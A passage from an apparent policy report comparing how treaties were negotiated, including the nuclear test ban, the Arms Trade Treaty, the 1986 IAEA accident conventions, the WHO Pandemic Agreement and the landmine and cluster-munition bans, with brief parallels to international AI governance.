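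Several of the missing states helped write the treaty or voted for it. Clinton was the first leader to sign, but the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia cited the American failure to ratify when it withdrew its own ratification, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The clause does not prevent a state from withdrawing its ratification, so the number of missing states can rise.

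Although the treaty is not in force, its signatories have built much of the verification system it calls for. Robert Floyd, the head of the preparatory organization, told Elena Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, an interview for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that more than 90 percent of the 337 planned monitoring sites and laboratories were ready. Russia hosts 32 of them and still sends in their data. On-site inspections cannot start until the treaty is in force, but in late 2026 about 250 experts were practicing them in Namibia, on the site of an imaginary test.

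Floyd told the General Assembly in August 2026 that countries had carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three listed states that never signed the treaty, carried out all the confirmed tests after September 1996. This is a good record for a treaty that is not in force, but the treaty is not the only reason for it. The five recognized nuclear powers had each stopped testing before they signed, although China did so only in July 1996.

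The restraint also looks less secure than it did. On October 30, 2025, President Donald Trump announced that the United States would resume testing for the first time since 1992, to be on equal terms with Russia and China, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). Trump accused both countries of testing in secret, which they deny. His first administration had already said that it would not seek ratification, so lawyers could argue over whether the United States still has any obligations as a signatory.

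### The Arms Trade Treaty

In 2013 the Assembly adopted another blocked treaty, and this one entered into force. The Arms Trade Treaty covers exports of conventional weapons, from rifles to warships. It forbids a transfer if the exporting government knows the buyer would use the weapons for genocide or war crimes, and requires governments to assess the risks of other sales. Governments negotiated it at UN conferences open to all members instead of in the Conference on Disarmament, but under the same consensus rule.

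The United States had insisted on that rule, according to Global News, a Canadian broadcaster. In July 2012 the United States asked for more time, and Russia and China quickly agreed. The Assembly called a final conference for March 18 to 28, 2013. This time the United States supported the text, but Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it. According to The Moscow Times' *Iran, North Korea, Syria Block UN Arms Trade Treaty*, they complained that the text was flawed and did not ban sales to rebel groups.

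Supporters of the arms trade treaty were better prepared than those of the test ban had been in 1996. The arrangements for the conference allowed them to go to the Assembly without a last-minute maneuver if consensus failed. More than 90 countries, including the United States, took the text there, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Trade Treaty Moves to UN Assembly*. The Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3 on April 2, five days after the conference ended. MercoPress' *UN approves first-ever historic arms trade treaty with 23 abstentions* (2013) reports that China, Russia and India were among the 23 states that abstained.

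The treaty needed 50 ratifications, from any states, to take effect, and it did so in December 2014. Among major exporters, Britain, France, Germany and Italy ratified it in 2014, and China, which had abstained, joined in 2020. The United States signed in 2013, but the Senate never approved the treaty, and in 2019 the Trump administration told the UN that the country did not intend to become a party. Russia and India never signed.

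### What a vote in the Assembly can change

The three treaties differ in how states adopted them, but the entry-into-force clause did more to decide what happened next.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Comprehensive test ban | Arms Trade Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **States that blocked consensus** | None | India, with Iran's support | Iran, North Korea, Syria |
| **Adoption** | Conference on Disarmament, 1992 | General Assembly, 1996 | General Assembly, 2013 |
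| **Ratifications required** | Any 65 | 44 named states | Any 50 |
| **Entry into force** | 1997 | Not yet | 2014 |
| **Main states that have not ratified** | Egypt, Israel, North Korea | China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, United States | India, Russia, United States |

Moving a treaty text to the General Assembly takes away individual governments' power to block it. In both cases, a handful of governments had prevented a large majority from adopting a finished treaty, and the majority then adopted it in the Assembly within a few weeks or days.

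The General Assembly cannot make a state ratify a treaty. It also left in place Article XIV, the veto that negotiators had written into the test ban, because Australia's supporters needed to keep the text intact. If they had reopened it to change that article, India could have pressed its other amendments, and China and Russia could have withdrawn their concessions on inspections and the scope of the ban. The 127 co-sponsors defeated India in New York, but they also preserved the clause that let India and eight other states keep the treaty from taking effect.

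The Arms Trade Treaty avoided that problem by not requiring any particular state to ratify it before it took effect, so it could begin without several of the largest exporters. It binds its parties, and China's accession shows that a power that abstained can later join, but it doesn't restrain Russian or American exports. The Chemical Weapons Convention also named no state, yet it brought in the two largest holders of chemical weapons, as well as China, India, Iran and Pakistan. Washington and Moscow had agreed on the main point before the other members finished the text, and that probably mattered more than the wording of the entry-into-force clause.

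Votes in the Assembly are also a poor guide to which states will ratify. When the Assembly voted on one of its regular test-ban resolutions, 184 states were in favor and only North Korea was against, according to *Record number of countries back CTBT resolution*, published by the CTBTO, the treaty's preparatory organization. Eight of the 44 listed states had still not ratified the treaty at the time.

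### The Conference since 1996

The Conference on Disarmament has not completed another treaty. In August 1998 it agreed to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in bombs, but the talks lapsed after a few weeks. In May 2009 it adopted a programme of work that included the same subject. Pakistan then kept the Conference from carrying it out, because a ban on future production would leave India with the larger stock.

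After that, much of the argument was about procedure. Beatrice Fihn's *Concluding plenary of the Chinese presidency* described how China's ambassador finished his turn in the chair in 2011 without a programme of work and recommended the 2009 programme as a basis for future discussion. Two years later, Fihn's *The CD takes a decision!* reported that the Conference had finally agreed to set up an informal working group to try to write a programme of work.

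UN Secretary-General António Guterres told members of the Conference on Disarmament in February 2024 that something looked wrong when a disarmament conference led to "no meaningful disarmament, year after year", according to Global Issues' *Deadlock over disarmament ‘not acceptable’* (2024). Members still blame each other. In early 2026 Russia's ambassador, Gennady Gatilov, accused Western governments of blocking the Conference's reports and programmes of work. The Venezuelan state newspaper Correo del Orinoco reported the accusation in *China y Rusia alertan de bloqueo occidental en negociaciones de control nuclear*, without a Western reply. The Conference adopted an agenda for 2026, with the nuclear arms race as its first item, and by August it had held its 1,794th plenary meeting.

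Australia's 1996 route to the General Assembly is of little help with this kind of deadlock. It worked because negotiators had already spent more than two years writing a treaty that nearly all of them would accept. On fissile material, the Conference has no agreed draft that a majority could take to the Assembly. States that want a treaty on a subject blocked in the Conference have to start a new negotiation elsewhere, as the General Assembly did for the 2017 nuclear weapons ban.

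## Treaties made in specialized bodies, on nuclear accidents and pandemics

Governments can also negotiate a treaty in an organization that already works on its subject. Such a body has a permanent staff and members who meet every year. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, IAEA member states wrote and adopted two conventions in five months. World Health Organization (WHO) members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty, which as of late 2026 is not yet open for signature. Unlike WHO, the IAEA is not formally a UN specialized agency, but states can make treaties in both in much the same way.

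### Two conventions in five months

On April 26, 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until April 28, after instruments in Sweden detected the fallout. Other countries lost two days in which they could have prepared, so early warning was an obvious subject for a treaty.

On May 21 the IAEA's Board of Governors, a smaller group of member states that oversees the agency's work, decided to have experts draft agreements on accident notification and emergency assistance. Experts from 62 states worked in Vienna from July 21 to August 15, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). All five recognized nuclear powers took part, as did Iran and Iraq, which were at war. The experts approved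 both texts by consensus. In late September a special session of the IAEA's General Conference, where every member state has a seat, adopted them.

The notification convention opened for signature on September 26 and took effect on October 27, according to the agency's circular *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It needed the consent of only three states, and a state could consent by signing, without ratifying. States that still had to ratify could declare that they would apply it provisionally. The assistance convention took effect on February 26, 1987, according to Wikipedia's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*.

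Under the notification convention, a state that has a nuclear accident must warn the countries it may affect, either directly or through the IAEA. It must also send them what it knows about the time and place, the assumed cause, the makeup of the radioactive release, the weather that could carry it, and the steps it is taking to protect people. But the duty applies only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The drafters did not define significance. Italy's expert complained that the state where the accident happened would judge whether it had to report, and refused to join the consensus on the convention's scope.

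The assistance convention requires less of its parties. A state can request help from the other parties, which must promptly decide whether they can provide any but may decline. The requesting state directs the help on its own territory.

### Why the talks moved so fast

Governments that wanted nuclear power had their own reasons to act, since a treaty on warnings and help could reassure voters without closing any reactors. Italy's expert said that his government would struggle to keep developing nuclear energy without public support. According to the IAEA's record of the debate, Indonesia's delegate told the special session that the future of the nuclear industry was at stake.

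The experts also had drafts to work from. Austria had complained in 1979 that the IAEA paid too little attention to the effects of nuclear plants across borders. In 1982 the agency set up two groups of experts, who wrote voluntary guidelines on exchanging information and on mutual assistance. In August 1986 the American expert said that until the last few months the international community had not been ready to adopt conventions on these subjects. The guidelines help to explain how the experts could finish in four weeks, but they did not lead to a treaty until the accident created the political will for one.

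Several delegates praised the IAEA's secretariat for its quick response, but this is weak evidence of how much it contributed, since diplomats usually thank the staff at closing meetings. The guidelines are a better sign of what a standing technical body can do, because the agency had prepared them before anyone urgently needed them.

The great powers still had to settle one serious dispute. Austria, China, France, Greece, Ireland and others wanted the duty to notify to cover every nuclear accident, including those involving nuclear weapons. The United States disagreed, and until the day before the final meeting its expert had instructions to oppose even an implicit mention of weapons. On the last morning, Iran's expert and several others asked the chairman, the Dutch ambassador van Gorkom, to try once more. He won agreement on an extra article, under which states "may notify" accidents that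 the convention does not otherwise cover.

The United States accepted this wording, and the American, Soviet, British and Chinese experts indicated that their governments would report weapons accidents voluntarily. France had preferred a wider convention but reserved the right to withhold information that could endanger its national security. The nuclear powers accepted a binding duty to report accidents at their other military facilities, including reactors.

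### What the experts left out

Neither convention sets rules for building or running reactors safely. The IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986), prepared for the special session, reaffirmed that each country with nuclear activities "is itself responsible" for their safety. Eight years later states concluded a separate Convention on Nuclear Safety, but its preamble, as reproduced in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), repeats that responsibility rests with the state and calls the treaty an "incentive Convention".

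The experts also left out compensation for victims in other countries, a question Austria's expert called particularly urgent. He found the overall compromise "somewhat disappointing". The conference put off work on the question in 1986. According to the IAEA's *International legal instruments corroborate liability safety regimes*, in 1988 states agreed on a protocol linking two existing liability conventions, and in 1997 they agreed on two more liability instruments.

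Governments probably accepted a duty to warn, but not common safety standards, largely because the duty requires almost nothing of a government until it has an accident, and in return its neighbors must warn it about theirs. Common standards would have affected the design, budget and operation of every reactor, including those in countries that trusted their own regulators. In AI, a treaty on reporting serious incidents would resemble the 1986 conventions. Limits on training or releasing frontier models would be much closer to the binding safety standards that IAEA members chose not to write, even after Chernobyl.

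Still, Sweden's expert noted that no earlier multilateral treaty had contained binding obligations like the 1986 duties. He added that governments might have to work out details, such as the level of radiation that should trigger a warning, in bilateral or regional agreements. Van Gorkom described the two conventions as a first step.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The pandemic talks also began in response to a disaster. In December 2021, nearly two years after the first cases of COVID-19, a special session of the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, set up a group to negotiate a treaty on pandemics. The negotiators missed their May 2024 deadline, and the Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement a year later, on May 20, 2025. WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but it does not bind any state yet because it cannot open for signature until the Assembly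 adopts an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS).

Under the annex, countries are meant to quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and the companies that use them are meant to share the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 percent of its production as it was made. It would donate at least half of that share, and WHO could buy the rest at affordable prices. These terms come from the main agreement, as summarized in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the treaty. WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need, but the negotiators have not settled which companies would count as participating manufacturers.

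The Assembly had wanted the annex by May 2026, but the negotiators missed that date and member states gave them another year. The ninth round of talks ended in Geneva on November 13, 2026, without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports progress and a renewed commitment to finish by May 2027. *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), an AFP report carried by Boursorama, says the negotiators plan three more rounds, in January, February and March.

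### Samples in exchange for vaccines

Most of the argument is about how firmly to tie access to samples and data to the sharing of benefits. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every regional group that spoke at the September 2026 round raised the subject of contracts, and that developing countries wanted these to bind the drug companies. African governments have proposed what they call a federated model, in which samples and data would stay with the country or region that collected them. A manufacturer could use them only after accepting that country's or region's terms of access and signing a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

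Some argue that manufacturers may be able to get a new virus's genetic sequence without going through any such system, in which case they would have little reason to sign a contract for it. Pakistan, speaking for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean members, answered that being able to get a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share faster if they can see what they get in return (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The disagreement matters for the annex because countries that find new pathogens have leverage over drug companies only if the companies need what those countries hold.

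Basic definitions are also unsettled. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports on the September round in *WHO*, an account for the Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries. Delegations discussed which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and to whom its advisory group should report. Some told Ramakrishnan that they saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, has urged them to hurry, telling the November round that they did not need "a perfect system for all time".

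The nuclear experts of 1986 faced a simpler problem than the pandemic negotiators. Any country with reactors could cause the next accident or lie downwind of it, so each had an interest in both giving and receiving warnings. In the pandemic talks, many of the countries that expect to supply samples make few vaccines and worry about paying for them. This difference in interests seems to explain the delay in reaching a pandemic agreement better than a lack of urgency does, since COVID-19 killed millions of people and Chernobyl killed far fewer.

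The two organizations also took different approaches to an issue their members could not settle. The IAEA's experts reduced theirs to a voluntary article and let the rest of the convention take effect. WHO's members moved theirs to an annex, which allowed the Assembly to adopt the main text in 2025, but the main text cannot take effect without the annex. Developing countries have good reason to want this link, because wealthy countries would be under less pressure to make concessions on vaccines if the main text were already in force. The link also means that a dispute over the annex holds up the rest of the agreement.

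### The American withdrawal from WHO

President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO on January 20, 2025, and told American officials to stop taking part in the pandemic talks. The US government says the withdrawal took effect on January 22, 2026. The withdrawal cannot be the main cause of the delay, because the negotiators had already missed their first deadline in 2024. The other members completed the main agreement four months after Trump's order.

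The American absence will matter more if the agreement takes effect, because several of the world's largest drug companies are American. The contracts planned under the annex would be between WHO and manufacturers, so an American company could sign one even though its government is not a party. But the company would have to want the samples or the goodwill, and its government could discourage it from signing or restrict exports in an emergency. The remaining members could probably outvote a few opponents in the Assembly, but a vote would not oblige any company to supply vaccines.

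### AI at the ITU and UNESCO

Two other UN agencies work on AI, but neither appears to have a mandate to negotiate limits on frontier systems. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) manages a binding treaty, the Radio Regulations, which covers radio frequencies and satellite orbits, according to IT-Online's *ITU sets sights on the Moon* (2026). In Doha in November 2026, 179 of its member states agreed on its priorities, which for AI were secure and interoperable use, technical standards, best practices and training for developing countries, according to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026). CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* notes that the ITU has restricted access to the full decisions, so this list relies on the ITU's own summary. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education,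 science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and the United States has given notice that it will leave the agency at the end of 2026. The two agencies also coordinated the secretariat for the first session of the General Assembly's AI dialogue, where governments exchange practices, according to the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Member states could give either agency a wider task if enough of them agreed. The IAEA's Board started the work of drafting conventions 25 days after Chernobyl, although the agency's founding statute does not expressly mention such work, as the IAEA has pointed out.

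## The Ottawa Process and the ban on landmines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes too close. It can stay live for years after the fighting has left the area. In 1997 the US government estimated that these mines killed or maimed more than 25,000 people a year. The CCW's original protocol on mines limited how armies could use them. States that wanted stricter rules reopened it at a review conference, which ended in Geneva on May 3, 1996.

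The conference, which decided by consensus, agreed on restrictions instead of a ban. The amended protocol extended the rules to civil wars and tightened them for "dumb" mines, which stay live indefinitely. But it left "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, almost untouched, according to Wurst's summer 1997 article *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*. It also defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) feared that governments would claim some other primary purpose for their mines.

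More than 40 states already supported a total ban, according to Maslen and Herby (1998) in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*. Both worked for the ICRC and were in its delegation at the later treaty talks. Yet by Wurst's count, only four states at the review conference had backed language calling for a comprehensive ban. As the conference closed, the Canadian delegation announced that Canada would host a meeting of states that wanted a ban.

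Fifty states, including the United States, took part fully in that meeting, held in Ottawa from October 3 to 5, 1996, and 24 more sent observers. The participants adopted a declaration to work for a ban treaty at the earliest possible date (Maresca 2009). Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, ended the closing session by inviting all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign one, which most of the delegates had not expected. Axworthy had set the deadline and the kind of treaty in advance, neither of which the CCW's members had been able to agree on.

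### Writing the text before the conference

Austria circulated a first draft within weeks that borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Canada led the process with a core group of Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland, according to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022). Human Rights Watch is a founding member of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), so it writes about the process as an advocate.

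| Date | Place | States present | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 3–5, 1996 | Ottawa | 74 | Canada's invitation |
| February 12–14, 1997 | Vienna | 111 | Comments on Austria's first draft; a second follows in March |
| April 24–25, 1997 | Bonn | 121 | Debate on verification, without agreement |
| June 24–27, 1997 | Brussels | 156 | 97 states endorse a declaration and send Austria's third draft to Oslo |
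| September 1–18, 1997 | Oslo | 122 | Treaty adopted |

In December 1996 the General Assembly voted 157 to none, with ten abstentions, to urge states to pursue a ban. The United States had sponsored the resolution but wanted the talks held in the Conference on Disarmament, whose members included China, India, Pakistan and Russia. The Conference could not agree on an agenda for 1997. On June 26, while the Brussels meeting was under way, it appointed an Australian ambassador to consult members about a possible mandate on mines. Even for that, the Syrian delegate had to leave the room so that the others could reach consensus.

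The participating states disagreed most about verification. Germany wanted inspections like those in disarmament treaties, while Mexico objected to them in principle and thought them impractical. The ICRC wanted as much verification as possible but urged governments not to let the question hold up the ban. One Western negotiator told Wurst that a few hundred hidden mines would matter less to this treaty than a secret nuclear explosion would to the test ban. After the Bonn meeting, Austria dropped the words "verification" and "on-site challenge inspection" from its text.

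The ICBL, a coalition of more than 1,000 non-governmental groups from 54 countries, wrote its own draft treaty, and the Austrian text included some of the draft's provisions. Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands each put at least one campaigner on their official delegations. An American negotiator reportedly called the result "a free for all". The ICBL and its coordinator, Jody Williams, shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize.

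### Who could vote in Oslo

Norway hosted the final conference in Oslo and recognized as participants only states that had formally supported the Brussels Declaration. The declaration called for a comprehensive ban on using, stockpiling, producing and transferring anti-personnel mines. Other states could attend as observers, without a vote. Governments that opposed a ban could veto it at the CCW, but in Oslo only those that had endorsed the ban had a formal say over the text.

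In *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, a report from the talks for the journal Disarmament Diplomacy, Velin (1997) writes that conference lists showed 90 participants and 32 observers. The observers included India, Pakistan, Russia and South Korea. China was on neither list.

If the participants failed to reach consensus, they could decide by a two-thirds majority. Because the conference started from a strong Austrian draft, this rule protected the draft from amendments as well as from a single state's veto. If all 90 participants had voted, an amendment would have needed 60 votes, so any 31 states could have blocked it. African states made up about a third of the participants, and several, including Angola and Mozambique, had some of the world's worst mine problems. The African states opposed any exceptions, so with a few allies they could have defeated any American amendment.

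The conference never took a vote. The chairman, Jakob Selebi of South Africa, judged where the majority stood and moved on. The evidence that the voting rule mattered is therefore indirect. Velin reports that the United States withdrew rather than force a vote it knew it would lose.

Some participants still had doubts about the ban, even though states had to endorse it before they could take part. Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to accept some of the American demands, Japan wanted a grace period, and Venezuela wanted to keep the right to use mines in "exceptional situations". The participants proposed at least 57 amendments. But the governments that wanted loopholes were a minority, and each had already endorsed a declaration without any.

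### What the United States asked for

The United States had followed the drafting meetings as an observer. On August 18, two weeks before the Oslo conference opened, it announced that it would take part and seek changes to the text, as Leklem reported in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*. The Institute for Policy Studies, an American think tank critical of Washington's position, describes the American demands as a package that the other states had to accept in full to obtain a US signature.

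The first American demand was an exception for Korea. About 37,000 American troops were stationed there, facing a North Korean army of one million, and Seoul was 27 miles from the border zone. In the White House's *Remarks by the President on Land Mines* (1997), President Clinton argued that mines would slow an invasion until reinforcements came, and that the minefields lay in an area without villages or civilians. The delegates discussed the exception at length and refused it.

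The United States also wanted to change the definition of a mine. Some of its weapons scattered anti-tank mines together with anti-personnel mines, which stopped enemy soldiers from clearing the anti-tank mines. The draft already allowed anti-tank mines with anti-handling devices, which explode when someone tampers with the mine they are attached to. The Americans proposed also allowing such devices "near" the mine. One delegate compared the idea to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow", and others asked what "near" meant.

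As Clinton complained, the treaty permitted other countries' anti-tank systems and outlawed the American ones, but the systems work differently. An anti-handling device endangers a person who interferes with the anti-tank mine, whereas a separate anti-personnel mine endangers anyone who walks past. Clinton's better argument was that the American mines destroyed themselves within a short time and so posed little risk to civilians. The other participants wanted a rule without technical exceptions, partly because the distinction between smart and dumb mines had weakened the CCW protocol.

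During the conference, the Americans replaced the Korean exception with a nine-year delay that any state could choose for certain obligations. The Independent reported that negotiators had been discussing a two-year phase-in period. Maslen and Herby report that participants considered a general transition period but dropped it when the United States said the proposed version was not enough for it to join early.

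The last major American demand was for a right to leave the treaty in war. Salon (1997) reported that the proposal would let a victim of aggression withdraw after six months. Some governments wanted no right of withdrawal, since a state was most likely to use it when the ban mattered most. The final text allows withdrawal on six months' notice, but a state that is in an armed conflict when that period ends remains bound until the conflict is over.

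The negotiating states refused the United States an exception for Korea partly because other governments wanted exceptions too. When one state proposed that any country could use mines temporarily "under exceptional circumstances", the others replied that this would undermine the entire treaty. Accepting the Korean exception would have made it harder to turn down similar requests. Delegates also told Velin that China and Russia would not sign an unambiguous ban in any case, so a weaker text would have gained one major power at most.

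On September 16 the American delegation asked for 24 hours to find support. Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton to suggest that the United States keep only its request for a long delay, an idea that the ICBL and the firmest supporters of the ban denounced. The next day the head of the delegation, Eric Newsom, announced that he had failed to win support, according to RFE/RL (1997), an American-funded broadcaster. Clinton said he could not sign. The last-minute American lobbying did not change the substance of the treaty, which the conference adopted on September 18.

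### What the treaty requires

The Mine Ban Treaty has 22 articles, and its supporters deliberately kept them short. Each party promises:

- never, under any circumstances, to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else do so;
- to destroy its stockpile within four years, except for the minimum needed for training in mine clearance;
- to clear all mined land under its control within ten years, although the other parties can vote to extend the deadline by up to ten years at a time;
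- to report every year on its stocks, minefields and progress;
- to help other parties with clearance and with the care of victims, if it is in a position to do so.

States may not attach reservations to the treaty. If a party suspects another of cheating, it can ask for an explanation, and a majority of the parties voting can then send a fact-finding mission. The promise not to help others do what the treaty bans also affects parties whose allies have not joined. The United States proposed an exception for mines on a party's territory that belonged to someone else, but the conference rejected it. Canada declared when it ratified that its soldiers could still take part in UN operations alongside forces that used mines.

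Delegates also argued over how many ratifications the treaty should need before it took effect. The ICRC pointed out that the 1949 Geneva Conventions had needed only two, while some governments wanted more than 40 because giving up mines affected their security. They settled on 40, which could come from any states. The treaty did not require particular countries to ratify it, as the nuclear test ban treaty does, so the great powers could not block it by staying out, as some countries have blocked the test ban.

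On December 3 and 4, 1997, 122 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa, according to *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* (2009). Maslen and Herby put the number at 121. Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified it at the signing. It entered into force on March 1, 1999, less than 18 months after its adoption. The CCW's amended mine protocol needed only 20 ratifications but took 31 months to enter into force, according to dates in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Wants Strengthened CCW Landmines Protocol*. Most of the Ottawa signatories had already decided to give up mines before they negotiated the treaty, which may explain its faster entry into force better than any feature of the text.

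The treaty has 162 parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), after Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew in 2025 and 2026. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have never joined.

### A ban without the main producers

Critics had predicted this before the treaty had a final text. In late 1996 Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the UN, told the First Committee that he could hardly imagine major producers joining an agreement they had not helped to draft. Without them, he said, "such an instrument would be senseless". Ralph Earle of the US arms control agency told the Conference on Disarmament in July 1997 that more than half its members had not endorsed the Brussels Declaration. He said those countries accounted for at least half of the world's past activity with anti-personnel mines.

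Some supporters of a ban shared the concern. Australia's foreign minister, Alexander Downer, welcomed the Oslo text but said that major users and producers "will have nothing to do with" it. A senator who called the treaty "immensely important" also said that there would be no worldwide ban until the United States signed, according to the Congressional Record.

Clinton went further and said that none of the major producers had been in Oslo. This was an exaggeration, because India, Pakistan and Russia had sent observers, and former producers such as Britain, France and South Africa had negotiated the text. But he was right that the countries most likely to go on making mines had not agreed to stop. The Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* noted that nearly three-quarters of the states expected to sign had no mines in their own soil. The number of signatures was therefore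 a poor measure of how many minefields the treaty would clear.

The organizers answered that they aimed to set a standard, and that the holdouts could join later. Axworthy said that the states in Oslo "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation. The ICRC had already told governments in Vienna that no major humanitarian treaty had universal support from the start. Many states took decades to ratify the 1925 protocol against poison gas, and two major powers voted against the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, yet most states came to observe both. Wurst pointed out that China and France had eventually joined the NPT, which they had not helped to write.

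The mine ban has not followed that precedent so far. Twenty-nine years have passed since it opened for signature, more than China and France took to join the NPT, and the five large military powers outside it have still not joined.

Supporters also argued that the ban would work without the holdouts, since its parties would stop buying mines and exporters would lose much of their market. Many parties would also benefit at home. Mozambique had as many as three million mines in the ground, and clearing them would protect its people whatever Russia or China did. A coalition that limited frontier AI would gain much less from its members' compliance, because the main risks would come from systems built in countries outside it.

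The critics preferred a treaty negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament, which never completed one on mines. The only agreement that included the main producers was the CCW protocol on mines. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee preferred that protocol because it expected countries of all kinds to ratify it, "unlike numerous other proposals". No CCW protocol has as many parties as the ban, but the amended mine protocol binds China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

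## The Oslo Process and the ban on cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, sometimes hundreds of them, over a wide area. Many of these submunitions fail to explode on landing and then lie in fields and villages much as landmines do. Laos, which the United States bombed heavily during the Vietnam War, has the worst contamination. Its deputy foreign minister told negotiators in 2008 that one survey had recorded more than 13,000 casualties of these weapons worldwide, 36 percent of them in Laos.

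In 2003 the CCW's parties adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded weapons of all kinds after a war, but it did not restrict the use of cluster munitions. Calls for a separate agreement grew after Israel used them widely in Lebanon in 2006. Some governments proposed negotiating one at the CCW's review conference that November, and Disarmament Diplomacy counted around 30 countries that wanted action. The proposal failed because several other countries opposed it and the CCW required consensus. On November 17, the last day of the conference, Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that his country would hold its own conference in Oslo in February. Canada had done much the same with landmines ten years earlier.

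### From Oslo to Dublin

Forty-nine states came to Oslo and 46 of them endorsed the final declaration, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Forty-six nations call for cluster-bomb ban* (2007). Japan, Poland and Romania did not. China, Israel, Russia and the United States did not attend.

The Oslo Conference on Cluster Munitions' *Declaration* (2007) committed the states that endorsed it to conclude a treaty by 2008 banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Britain, France and Germany, which used or produced the weapons, could endorse this wording and still hope that the treaty would allow some of their own models. The wording gave the process a wide membership but left open which weapons the treaty would ban.

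Norway led the process with Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru. This core group drafted the text and revised it after each conference. UN negotiators often put rival wordings side by side in brackets and argue over each one. Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for the ban, thinks the core group saved a good deal of time by circulating a single text without brackets.

The main conferences met in Lima in May 2007, Vienna in December and Wellington in February 2008. In Wellington the participants chose the core group's draft of January 21 as the starting point for the final talks in Dublin. Governments could put proposed changes in a compendium attached to the Wellington Declaration, but the draft stayed as it was. Only states that had subscribed to the declaration could take part fully in Dublin, and 107 did, including Japan. Another 20 attended as observers, among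 them Greece, Poland, Romania, Turkey and Ukraine.

The *Final Document* (2008) of the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions contains the conference's rules of procedure and the summary records of its public meetings. Delegates were to seek general agreement, but could decide by a two-thirds vote if they failed to reach it. As in the mine ban talks, this rule protected a strong draft from amendments, and the conference settled the text without such a vote.

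The president, the Irish ambassador Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, gave the hardest articles to "Friends of the President", diplomats who consulted the delegations informally and came back with new wording. If delegations still disagreed, the Friend would submit whatever version he or she thought best. This was quick, but the informal meetings were in English, without interpreters, and Costa Rica, Panama, Niger and others objected when Britain proposed to move one dispute into them. The public records also show what governments asked for more clearly than how they settled their disagreements.

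### Which weapons to ban

On the first day the British delegation described three camps. Some states wanted to ban every conceivable cluster munition, others wanted to exempt the ones they used, and a third group wanted criteria for what made a weapon unacceptably harmful.

Canada argued against assuming that all present and future cluster munitions would be too inaccurate to use lawfully. Laos rejected the idea that any of them caused "acceptable" harm. Indonesia warned against exempting technologies that armies had not yet used, because nobody could properly assess their effects. Eight states, including Argentina, Lebanon and Mexico, formally proposed having no exemption for advanced models.

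The ICRC took a middle position. It had supported a total ban on anti-personnel mines, but it saw submunitions as different because they were not designed to fail on impact or to target civilians. The harm came from their inaccuracy, unreliability and use in massive numbers, and better design might in principle reduce it.

Don MacKay, New Zealand's ambassador, led the consultations on the definition. He began with a list of separate features that might exempt a weapon from the ban. Several delegations then proposed requiring a combination of features, and his next draft did so. Norway proposed adding a minimum weight for each submunition, and France supported it. The ICRC thought a weight limit would stop manufacturers from finding other ways to make up for a cap on the number of submunitions. Finland doubted that criteria based on number and weight would suit future technology, and Spain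 called the cap arbitrary.

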